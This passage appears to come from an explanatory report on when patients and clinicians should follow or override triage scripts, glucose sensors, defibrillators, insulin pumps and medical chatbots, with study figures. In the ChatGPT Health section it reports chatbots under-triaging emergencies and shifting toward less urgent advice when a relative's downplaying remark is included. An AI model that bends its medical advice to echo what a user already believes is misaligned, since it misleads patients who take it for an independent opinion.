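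NHS Digital went no further, arguing that worry varies greatly between parents and that physical signs of failing organs are usually better at separating very ill children from the rest. A longer conversation about worry could also delay an ambulance. It made a similar argument about earlier visits to a doctor, because many callers have had one, the visits can mean very different things, and sending all those callers to a clinician would slow down everyone's care. It preferred to add questions about breathlessness and confusion to the pathway for vomiting blood. It said that answering yes to both in Esma's case would have led to an ambulance in the category meant to arrive within two hours nine times out of ten.

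The argument that extra questions cause delay is persuasive when the script is about to send an ambulance, but weaker when it is leading to a six-hour wait, because one more question would take a few seconds. In 2016 NHS England said it would look into asking callers about recent contact with the health service. By 2022 the only earlier contact that changed the outcome was with 111 itself. Somebody who rings three times in four days must speak to a clinician on the third call unless they need an ambulance.

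Other coroners have criticised the software. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Oscar Keenan*, about a baby who died of sepsis, the coroner called the 111 algorithm "not effective in assessing the deteriorating newborn". A GP rang back within the hour and sent the family straight to hospital, but Oscar died the same day. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau*, about a three-year-old who also died of sepsis, the coroner had heard that a child with breathing problems would probably get a different ambulance response depending on which of two triage systems handled the call.

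Coroners' reports can identify faults in the script, but they cannot show how often it fails, because coroners investigate deaths. They do not report on calls where the script sends an ambulance to a child whose parents thought it was just a cold. A fair comparison between the script and human judgement would have to include those calls.

### When the parents name the disease

William's mother did not know what was wrong with him, but the parents of Oliver Shelley, who was 17, feared he had meningitis. They said so when they rang 999, the emergency number, on 22 July 2024. *Oliver Shelley* (Henderson, 2026), the coroner's report on his death, records that he had a rash that did not fade under pressure, was vomiting and was not fully conscious. The call began at 14.51. The call-taker, who was using NHS Pathways, could not decide which symptom was the main one and at 14.57 asked for help, including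 whether the system had a meningitis pathway, which it did not. According to NHS England, the colleague who gave the advice was senior but not a clinician, and the case then went into a queue for a clinician to review.

No ambulance came, so Oliver's parents drove him to hospital and arrived at about 15.55. The service had promised to ring back within 20 minutes, but took an hour and 41 minutes. He died at 23.30 of septicaemia caused by meningococcal bacteria. The jury described the infection as overwhelming and did not find that an ambulance would have saved him.

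Henderson wanted NHS Pathways to include a dedicated sepsis algorithm. She also worried that the call-taker's title, "emergency medical advisor", could mislead the public about someone with only in-house training. NHS England answered that local ambulance services choose their own titles and that the script already screened for sepsis. Whether the call-taker had picked behaviour change, rash, vomiting or headache, the next questions would have established that Oliver could not carry out normal activities and had this kind of rash. That combination, which appears in more than 100 pathways, triggers an ambulance response.

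If NHS England is right, choosing any of the four symptoms would have got Oliver an ambulance, but the call-taker got stuck looking for the correct one to start from. NHS England argues for spreading the sepsis questions across many pathways because callers often don't recognise sepsis. That is a good reason, and William's mother was one such caller, but it is weaker for callers who have recognised the danger and say so. The script could include a route for them alongside the other questions.

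The ambulance service accepted that the call-taker had not followed procedure, but found that staff struggled with calls like this one and that a sepsis algorithm would help them. It has since told staff to involve a clinician earlier when symptoms are multiple or unclear. NHS England said the family's fear of meningitis was another reason to have involved a clinician early.

### One question, nearly 190,000 answers

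Researchers can test NHS Digital's claim that physical signs are usually more informative than parental worry. In *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (2025), Mills, Lin and colleagues in Melbourne describe how hospital staff asked parents and other carers, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before taking each set of vital signs (heart rate, breathing and so on). Over 26 months they collected nearly 190,000 answers about more than 24,000 children.

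About 4.7% of the answers were yes. But staff asked repeatedly, and 19.5% of the children (4,721 of 24,239) had a carer who said yes at least once, according to *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal by two emergency doctors from Don't Forget the Bubbles. Of these 4,721 children, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others.

About seven in 100 children with a worried parent went to intensive care, compared with about two in 100 whose parent never reported worry. Worry was associated with nearly four times the risk, but staff who responded to every worried parent would have assessed 13 or 14 children who did not go to intensive care for each one who did. Not all of those assessments would have been false alarms, because a child can get worse, need antibiotics and recover on an ordinary ward.

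In the same figures, roughly 325 of the children who went to intensive care had a carer who had said they were worried, and about 350 did not. The question therefore picked out just under half of these children, while 81% of those who stayed out of intensive care had carers who never said they were worried. The matching figures for Epic's first sepsis alert at Michigan were 33% and 83%. The patients and outcomes differ too much to show which works better, but the question costs almost nothing, and its results were at least in the same range as those of a widely sold piece of software.

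Some worried parents had children who already looked ill, so the researchers adjusted for age, urgency at arrival, vital signs and several other factors. Children with a worried carer had 4.0 times the odds of intensive care before adjustment and 1.7 times the odds after it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.1). Much of the raw difference therefore reflected things staff could see. The remaining association was still stronger than that for any single abnormal vital sign. There were only a handful of deaths, and the adjusted analysis found no clear association between carers' worry and death.

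In 1,898 cases, a child had both a worried carer and abnormal vital signs. The worry came first in 19% of these cases, by a median of 7.3 hours.

This counts against NHS Digital's position but does not refute it. The Melbourne parents were already in hospital with their children, where serious illness is much more common than among callers to a telephone line. Suppose that one in every 1,000 children whose parents ring 111 will need intensive care (an invented figure) and that the question works as well by phone as it did in Melbourne. Only about one in 400 worried parents would then have a child who needed it. Asking the question might still be worthwhile, but sending an ambulance for every yes would not be.

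The study also doesn't establish that asking parents helps children. Staff recorded an answer for only a third of eligible visits and may have asked more often when a child looked ill. The analysis did not account for long-term illnesses, which could make parents more worried and intensive care more likely. When parents said their child was getting worse, staff were also supposed to start the hospital's escalation procedure, so worry may have caused some of the admissions it appeared to predict. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare children in hospitals that ask the question with similar children in hospitals that don't. Mills and colleagues say the effect of adding parents' concern to early warning systems still has to be worked out. In New South Wales, the Clinical Excellence Commission's *Worried they are getting worse* (2025) already tells clinicians to ask all families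 the question and to keep translations at hand.

### Martha's Rule

Martha's Rule gives families in England's hospitals a way to demand a second look. It is named after Martha Mills, who injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle at 13, developed sepsis in hospital and died in 2021. Her family had said that she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. No algorithm overruled her parents, who blame factors that include "hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' resistance to being challenged" in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months*.

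Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff who thinks a patient is deteriorating and that nobody is responding can ask a different team for a review. Patients, families and carers can do the same by ringing a dedicated number, but the rule does not cover a parent calling 111 from home. It began at 143 pilot sites in 2024 and has since spread to other hospitals. In June 2026 the government announced that it would extend the rule to all maternity settings, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026). Emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

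By February 2026 the helplines had taken 12,301 calls, and NHS England counted 524 "potentially life-saving" transfers to more intensive care. Healthcare Today puts the total at more than 19,000 calls by July. The most recent detailed breakdown, NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), covers 13,481 calls:

| Result of the call | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Not about acute deterioration | 9,145 | 68% |
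| Deterioration, no change in care | 1,832 | 14% |
| Deterioration, other change in treatment | 1,930 | 14% |
| Deterioration, transfer of care | 574 | 4% |

Of the 574 cases counted as transfers, only 200 were recorded as moves to intensive care or a high-dependency unit. Another 203 were referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward. Many of the calls that were not about deterioration were still about real problems, such as late medication. Staff made only one call in seven, but 60% of their calls were about deterioration, compared with 29% of calls from families.

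NHS England also checked the patients' early warning scores from before the calls. Nurses calculate these scores from vital signs, and a high score triggers a review. In 81% of the deterioration calls with a recorded score, the score was too low to trigger a review, and more than two-thirds of those patients then had a change in treatment or a transfer. People ring the helpline when nobody has responded to them, so a family has less reason to call if a high score has already brought a doctor. The 81% figure therefore does not show that the scores miss four in five deteriorating patients. NHS England advises caution and says that it did not collect the data to compare the two methods.

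The figures also have no comparison group. Some of the 574 patients might have moved to the same ward an hour later without a call, and others might have died waiting, but nobody can tell from these records how many. A three-year national evaluation began in July 2026.

An earlier evaluation at three hospitals found that patients, families and staff felt Martha's Rule gave them more of a voice. It also found barriers for people who are isolated, have cognitive impairments or have difficulty with the language. In a survey of 2,047 people in September 2025, 32% had heard of the rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know of it.

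## When do patients obey a device or chatbot against their own judgement?

A parent who rings 111 or a hospital helpline can usually reach a clinician eventually. Someone who wakes at home to a glucose alarm, or types symptoms into a chatbot, has only the output and how they feel to go on, with no nurse or pharmacist to check for a bad reading before they take a dose.

### False lows

A continuous glucose sensor, which many people with diabetes wear on the arm, has a thin filament that sits just under the skin. An enzyme on the filament reacts with glucose in the fluid between the cells and produces a tiny electric current. In simplified form, the sensor converts the current using a sensitivity that the factory set in advance:

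displayed glucose = current / sensitivity.

If a faulty filament produces only a third of the expected current, a true blood glucose level of 180 mg/dL appears as 60, which is below the usual threshold of 70 for low blood glucose.

People with diabetes learn to act quickly on a low reading, because a real one can cause confusion or unconsciousness. The usual advice is to take about 15 grams of fast-acting sugar and check again after 15 minutes. Doing this once for a false alarm does little harm, but a sensor that keeps reading low for days is dangerous. The wearer eats sugar or skips insulin and their real glucose rises, but the sensor still reads low, so they skip more insulin. Without enough insulin, the body burns fat and produces acids called ketones, which can build up and cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency. If the sensor controls an insulin pump, the pump may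 cut the dose by itself, although such systems help most users.

In late 2025 Abbott Diabetes Care found that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave readings that were too low. By 14 November it had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. Abbott wrote to customers on 24 November, and the FDA issued an early alert on 2 December and later gave the recall its most serious classification. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that about three million sensors in the United States were affected and that all the deaths occurred elsewhere. By 7 January 2026 reported injuries had risen to 860 and reported deaths were still at seven, according to FOX 13's *FDA* (2026).

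Such reports record that a wearer of a suspect sensor was harmed, but often omit what the wearer saw on the screen, what they did about it or what a correct reading would have changed. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reports that about 60 of the injuries happened in the United States. Nobody has published how many of the three million sensors misread, and some injuries will have gone unreported, so the totals don't give a rate. The counts may also combine wearers who felt thirsty and ill but believed the sensor anyway with wearers who had no reason to doubt it. Only the first group obeyed a device against their own judgement.

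The recall notices told users to take a finger-prick reading with a blood glucose meter when the sensor did not match their symptoms (Particle.news, *FDA Issues Early Alert on Certain FreeStyle Libre 3 Sensors*). This is a good check because the meter tests a drop of blood on a separate strip, so it does not share the sensor's fault. But it depends on the wearer noticing a mismatch. After years of diabetes some people stop feeling the shaking and sweating that warn of low glucose, so feeling well does not prove that a low reading is false. Sensors can also read too high. In September 2024 Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors for this fault, which could lead a wearer to take too much insulin, and Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) mentions two injuries. So a mismatch is a reason to measure again, rather than to trust symptoms over the sensor.

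### Feeling as tired as the tracker suggests

Wearers can't check a sleep score from memory because they were asleep for most of the period it covers, whereas they can check a glucose reading in a minute. Two experiments used invented sleep scores to see how people would respond.

Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo sleep affects cognitive functioning*, asked 164 people how well they had slept. They then told some participants, chosen at random, that they had spent an above-average 28.7% of the night in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and told others that they had spent a below-average 16.2%. On tests of rapid mental addition and listing words, scores followed the invented figure rather than how well participants said they had slept. Two other tests showed no such effect.

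Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia*, gave 63 people with insomnia a wrist monitor and then made-up feedback about their sleep. Those told they had slept badly reported lower mood, less alert thinking and more sleepiness than those told they had slept well. Some may have reported what they thought the researchers expected, which is less of a worry with the addition test. In both experiments a researcher gave the false score, and a score from a phone app may carry less weight.

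Sleep clinicians have met patients who trust their tracker even after a better test contradicts it. *Orthosomnia* (Baron, Abbott and colleagues, 2017) describes three people who sought treatment largely because of their trackers' data. One of them spent a night in a sleep laboratory, where electrodes recorded her brain activity and showed that she had slept deeply. She asked why, then, her Fitbit showed her sleeping poorly. The clinicians also worried that patients were staying in bed longer to improve their numbers, which can make insomnia worse. The paper covers only three cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common this is.

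Wrist devices that rely on motion are a poor measure of sleep in people with insomnia because they infer sleep from stillness. *Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia decreases the discrepancy* points out that they may score a person who is lying awake as asleep. Patients with insomnia who say they slept less than the device recorded may well be right.

### Wrong answers that read well

Patients have no equivalent of the finger-prick test for checking a chatbot's answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of chatbot voices, notes that laypeople are not trained to weigh one possible diagnosis against another, so they have little independent basis for checking a system's suggestions.

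Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, tested whether people notice bad answers. They took patients' questions and doctors' replies from a health website and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer the same questions. Physicians sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. The 300 participants, none of them medical experts, could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies and were about as willing to follow them.

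The questions were other people's, so no participant had a symptom or a judgement of their own to compare with the text. GPT-3 is very old, and current models make far fewer mistakes. But they also write better, and this experiment gives no reason to think readers would catch the mistakes that remain.

### What the volunteers left out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study from Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to work through medical scenarios rather than rate finished answers. Participants said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

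When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the volunteer's opening message left out important details. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about two-thirds of the time, so accuracy fell by roughly 30 percentage points before the volunteer had any good advice to follow. It fell by roughly another 30 because volunteers did not include the right condition in their final answer. Choosing was hard because most of the conditions the models suggested were wrong. Small differences in wording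 also changed the advice. Two volunteers described much the same signs of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

These volunteers had a low adoption rate, in the sense used earlier for clinicians, and would have done better if they had followed the right suggestion more often. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, also points to missing details as a problem. It describes a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT-4.0 deliberately incomplete questions of the kind people ask about themselves. Expert and non-expert judges both accepted only 31% of the chatbot's 94 answers as correct.

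All of these models have since had several successors, which may be better at getting missing details from people. High scores on written cases would not show whether they are, because GPT-4o and the others already did well on those.

### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They ran each case in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as one from a relative playing down the symptoms. The chatbot had to pick one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The study log lists the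 underlying model as GPT-5-mini.

News reports concentrated on the finding that ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care for 51.6% of emergencies. That was 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions. For an asthma attack, it recommended too little care in 28 of 32 responses, often on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences. For diabetic ketoacidosis, it did so in 5 of 32, and at least one of those responses identified the condition but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. After criticism from a peer reviewer, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 cases. Obeying it would more often have meant an unnecessary appointment, since it recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of responses about patients who could safely have stayed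 at home.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They changed how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer. The share of emergencies with too low a recommendation varied accordingly:

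| Patient's message | Model answers with a letter | Model answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original clinical wording | 17% | 35% |
| Everyday wording | 21% | 50% |

The prose answers were better than the 50% figure suggests. Every one that counted as a miss still told the patient to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. Of the 48 prose answers to these cases, 34 also gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone test was high or if the patient had no way to test. A doctor who checked a sample rated most of the advice safe.

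A conditional answer requires the patient to check which condition applies. Someone with a ketone meter who reads to the end will probably be fine, but someone who stops at "see a doctor today" has followed only half of the advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that researchers should let the model ask its questions and give it scripted answers before scoring it. Neither of these studies involved patients, so they measured the advice but not how people acted on it.

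### How many people do what the chatbot suggests?

The best figures on whether people act on a chatbot's advice come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. The figure was 73% among people who had discussed health, and 62% even for the problems that people rated most severe.

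In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although they had only chatted about hobbies. People seem to say yes to this question easily, and the researchers could not check the answers. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them, so the trial measured compliance with mostly sensible suggestions. Nobody asked participants what they had already been planning to do when the conversation began. Someone who already meant to walk more, and did so after GPT-4o recommended it, followed the advice without giving up their own judgement.

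*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) did record people's plans first, but the plans were about money, not health. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another participant acting as an adviser. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

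Many patients don't consult a chatbot even when offered one. In an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits, described in *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a free chatbot to randomly chosen patients at a large Chinese hospital. Only 17% of them used it before their appointment. In a survey, patients with access said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, but hospital records showed that they kept appointments, bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as other patients.

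### Preferring a human

When asked in general terms, most people say they would prefer a doctor to a machine. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* summarises research in which participants strongly preferred human experts to AI, apparently more so for health than for finance. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when a doctor would carry it out, compared with 26% when an equally accurate computer would. They argue that people expect a machine to overlook whatever is unusual about them. William Mead's 111 call is a reason to take that concern seriously.

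This seems at first to conflict with Shekar's finding that participants trusted GPT-3's mistakes. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) suggests an explanation. The researchers showed more than 2,000 people identical medical advice and varied only the label giving its source. People who thought an AI had produced it, alone or with a doctor, found it less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it. So the AI label lowers trust, though the text itself can raise it. People who consult a chatbot already know the answer comes from an AI and have decided to read it anyway.

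Polls show the same split between attitude and use. In an IBM survey of 2,257 people in Britain and Ireland, described in *Consumers turn to AI in UK's information vacuum* (2025), most were not confident about making any decision based on AI input alone. *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports a poll for the price-comparison site Uswitch in which 18% of respondents, and 40% of Generation Z, had made a personal decision based only on a chatbot's advice. Commercial polls deserve some suspicion, but these two results are compatible, because the people who had relied on a chatbot alone were a minority.

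### From distrust to obedience

Wording affects whether people follow advice, and a single confident answer is easier to obey than a list of possibilities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes researchers who found that language models settle too early on one diagnosis, whereas clinicians keep several open and refine them. People still notice weak reasoning on at least some subjects. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which moral advice from an AI lost most of its influence when it was poorly justified. People are less able to tell a poor justification from a good one when the advice is medical.

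Warnings offer little protection if they appear every time. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined thousands of language model answers about mental health treatment. When a patient asked an open question, 95.5% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, but only 9.8% said that the chatbot was not a doctor. Because nearly every answer recommends a professional, patients cannot use that advice to judge whether their particular problem needs one. UCSF's staff had the same difficulty with dose warnings.

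Past success matters more for devices. A Libre 3 sensor updates every minute, or about 20,000 times over its two weeks of use, and most wearers have used many sensors without trouble. When they put on one from a faulty batch, they trust it because the earlier ones worked. That trust is reasonable, but it is also why a fault could continue for days.

Sometimes a chatbot's advice reflects what the patient's family has already said. In Ramaswamy's borderline cases, a remark such as a relative playing down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, mostly towards less urgent care. A man whose wife thinks his chest pain is indigestion may mention this to the chatbot, read that it is probably indigestion, and mistake the reply for an independent second opinion.

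When seeing a doctor is expensive, even mild reassurance from a chatbot can lead a patient to stay at home. Suppose, with invented values, that a visit costs $150 in money and lost time, and that catching a serious illness today is worth $3,000. By the same reasoning as for fluids in suspected sepsis, the visit is worthwhile when the chance of serious illness is above 5%. A woman who puts her chance at 10% should go, but if a chatbot's answer lowers her estimate to 4%, she will stay at home. If the visit cost her only a $20 bus trip, the threshold would be under 1%, and she would go even though she believed the chatbot just as much.

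Respondents to IBM's survey said they used AI mainly for convenience and speed, and the article about the survey links AI's growing use to cuts to public health advice. Someone who can't get an appointment for three weeks often has no practical alternative to the chatbot's judgement except their own, which they were already unsure of when they consulted it.

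## When does following the machine give better results than overriding it?

It is hard to say in advance when people should obey a chatbot, because they ask chatbots almost any medical question. An automated external defibrillator (AED), the device in the box on a station wall, determines only whether an electric shock could help someone who has collapsed. Its makers designed it to instruct people with no medical knowledge, and there is strong evidence that they should follow its instructions.

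### A machine built to be obeyed

In many cardiac arrests the heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering that pumps no blood. A shock can stop the quivering and give a normal rhythm a chance to return. If the heart has no electrical activity, a shock won't restart it. Both kinds of patient are unconscious and have no pulse, so a bystander can't tell them apart.

The bystander switches on the AED and sticks two pads to the patient's chest, where they pick up the heart's electrical signal. An algorithm measures features such as the height and speed of the waves and classifies the rhythm as shockable or not. Rescuers have to stop pressing on the chest during the analysis because compressions distort the signal. According to *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, they normally pause every two minutes, and the pauses lower the chance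 of survival. If the rhythm is shockable, the AED charges itself and a recorded voice tells the bystander to stand clear and press the button. The bystander can choose not to press it, but on an ordinary public model, pressing it does nothing unless the algorithm has advised a shock.

*Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2004) reports a trial that randomly assigned 993 sites in North America, mostly public places such as shopping centres, to two emergency plans. Volunteers at half the sites learned only resuscitation, while those at the other half also learned to use an AED. At the AED sites, 30 people survived out of 128 cardiac arrests, compared with 15 out of 107 at the other sites. Nobody received an inappropriate shock. The AED sites also had more volunteers, which may explain part of the difference in survival. Only two of the survivors collapsed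 in residential buildings.

*Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,091 occasions on which an AED advised a shock. The advice was wrong on 44 of them (4%), and only two of those 44 led to a shock that changed the patient's heart rhythm. On 59 occasions the patient did not get the advised shock. The operator failed to give it 33 times, someone removed the device 17 times, and the operator pressed the "off" button eight times. Few of these people can have meant to overrule the machine, but anyone who did had little to gain, because the advice was right 96% of the time and they had no way to spot the exceptions.

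Professionals can also cause delays. Salvucci (2010), in *Literature Review*, summarises a study of 110 patients who still needed a shock when paramedics switched from an AED to their own equipment. In almost two-thirds of cases, the next shock came later than the AED would have given it. Survival was 52% (11 of 21) when the shock came on time and 21% (7 of 34) when it was more than two and a half minutes late. The groups are small, and some delays may have occurred because the patients were sicker, but the link between delay and lower survival remained after the researchers adjusted for age and the state of the heart rhythm.

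An AED's advice is good for bystanders because their own judgement would be much worse, but it doesn't follow that paramedics should obey it too. *Manual Versus Semiautomatic Rhythm Analysis and Defibrillation for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Nehme, Andrew and colleagues, 2017) covers 14,776 cardiac arrests before and after Australian paramedics stopped reading the rhythm themselves and let the machine do it. The share of patients with a shockable rhythm who got a shock within two minutes of the crew's arrival rose from 58.9% to 69.2%, but the adjusted odds of leaving hospital alive fell by 29%. Other things may have changed over the same years, but a plausible explanation is that a trained paramedic can read the screen in a moment, while the machine needs a longer pause in compressions.

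### A new insulin dose every few minutes

Automated insulin delivery goes further than an AED, because nobody has to press a button. A glucose sensor sends readings to an algorithm, which runs on the pump or on a phone and adjusts the dose. The algorithm acts on a forecast as well as the current reading. In its simplest form,

predicted glucose = current glucose + (rate of change × minutes ahead).

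Suppose a girl's glucose is 130 mg/dL, which is normal, but falling by 2.5 mg/dL a minute. At that rate it would be 55 in 30 minutes, which is dangerously low, so the pump stops or reduces her insulin now. Real algorithms also account for insulin still working from earlier doses and any meal the wearer has entered. Some, such as the Cambridge algorithm used in *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*, use model predictive control. They forecast the results of several possible doses, start delivering the best one, and repeat the calculation when new readings arrive. Most systems are hybrids, in which the wearer still has to enter meals.

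Trials of automated insulin delivery usually measure the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials of one system in people with type 1 diabetes and found a gain of 11.75 percentage points, or nearly three hours a day. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* found a similar gain in children under six. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 participants and found a gain of 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day.

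These trials compared automated systems with ordinary treatment, so they do not show what happened when a wearer overruled a particular dose. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 people on dialysis. The only episode of severe low blood sugar during automated treatment happened while the algorithm wasn't running, but a single event proves little. The main danger of intervening is taking too much insulin. Insulin takes hours to finish working, so a wearer who sees a high reading and injects more may be adding to a correction the pump has already given.

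A wearer can also have information that the algorithm lacks. If the girl is about to play football, her muscles will soon use more glucose, but no sensor can detect that before she starts playing. She should enter the exercise into the system or eat something first.

### Formulas, experts and broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a fixed formula, on matters such as who would do well in training and who would reoffend after prison. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

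Later studies mostly found the same. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Statistical methods were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, which suggests that meeting the patient does not always improve a prediction.

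Formulas have two advantages over doctors. They give the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a doctor's answer may vary with tiredness or the previous patient. Statisticians can also set the weight of each fact from thousands of outcomes, most of which an individual doctor never learns.

Meehl also described an exception, in which a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. A broken leg is easy to verify, its effect on the evening is nearly certain, and it happens too rarely for the formula to include it. Meehl worried that experts would see such exceptions everywhere and override the formula far too often.

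The dialysis catheter that made Adam Hart refuse to give fluids was a broken leg in this sense. A vague feeling that a patient is unusual doesn't qualify. Parents' worry falls in between, because the Melbourne study found it informative but far from conclusive. That justifies adding the parents' answer to the score, and perhaps having someone look at the child, but not letting the answer override the score.

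### Counting good and bad overrides

Whether people should be free to override a machine depends on how their overrides turn out as a group. Some correct a wrong answer and others spoil a right one, so

right answers with overrides = machine's right answers + corrections − spoiled answers.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the machine is right in 900. Clinicians override it in 120 cases, correcting an error in 40 and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 80. That leaves 900 + 40 − 80 = 860 right answers, 40 fewer than if they had always followed the machine.

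These clinicians have some skill at spotting errors. They caught 40 of the machine's 100 mistakes and rejected only 80 of its 900 right answers, or 9%. Their overrides still made the results worse because right answers were nine times as common as wrong ones. The more accurate the machine becomes, the more selective people have to be for their overrides to help.

The count also has to allow for harm. Let *G* be the harm that an average correction prevents and *L* the harm that an average spoiled answer causes. Overriding is the better policy when

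corrections × *G* > spoiled answers × *L*.

If overrides correct 40 of the machine's answers and spoil 80, overriding gives better results only when the average benefit of a correction (*G*) is more than twice the average harm of a spoiled answer (*L*). If the corrections catch heart attacks the machine missed and the spoiled answers lead only to an extra blood test, clinicians should keep overriding, even though this makes the final decisions less accurate.

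A hospital can also turn Meehl's exception into a policy by allowing only overrides that rest on a fact a colleague could check, such as an allergy missing from the record. Suppose that 35 of the 120 overrides met this test, and that 30 of them were corrections and five were mistakes. If staff made only those 35, they would finish with 925 right answers, more than the machine alone or the machine with all 120 overrides.

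In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the language model system CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), while physicians who had seen its advice were right in 608 (82.6%). The physicians corrected CORA 31 times but gave a wrong answer 67 times when CORA's was right. On these multiple-choice questions, they would have done better on average by always copying CORA, even though they would have accepted all 92 of its errors.

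### Does a doctor improve the AI's answer?

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was the first trial to cast serious doubt on whether a doctor with a language model outperforms either one alone, as researchers used to expect. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 by itself did much better than either group.

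One possible reason was that physicians didn't know how to use the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its analysis with the physician's and listed the disagreements (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Seventy physicians used it, some before forming their own opinion and some after. Both groups scored higher than physicians using ordinary resources.

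Newer trials used harder cases. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, complex cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. *RareLens* (2026) tested a system for rare diseases and counted how often the system or the physicians handled a case successfully from start to finish.

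| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (GPT-4) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
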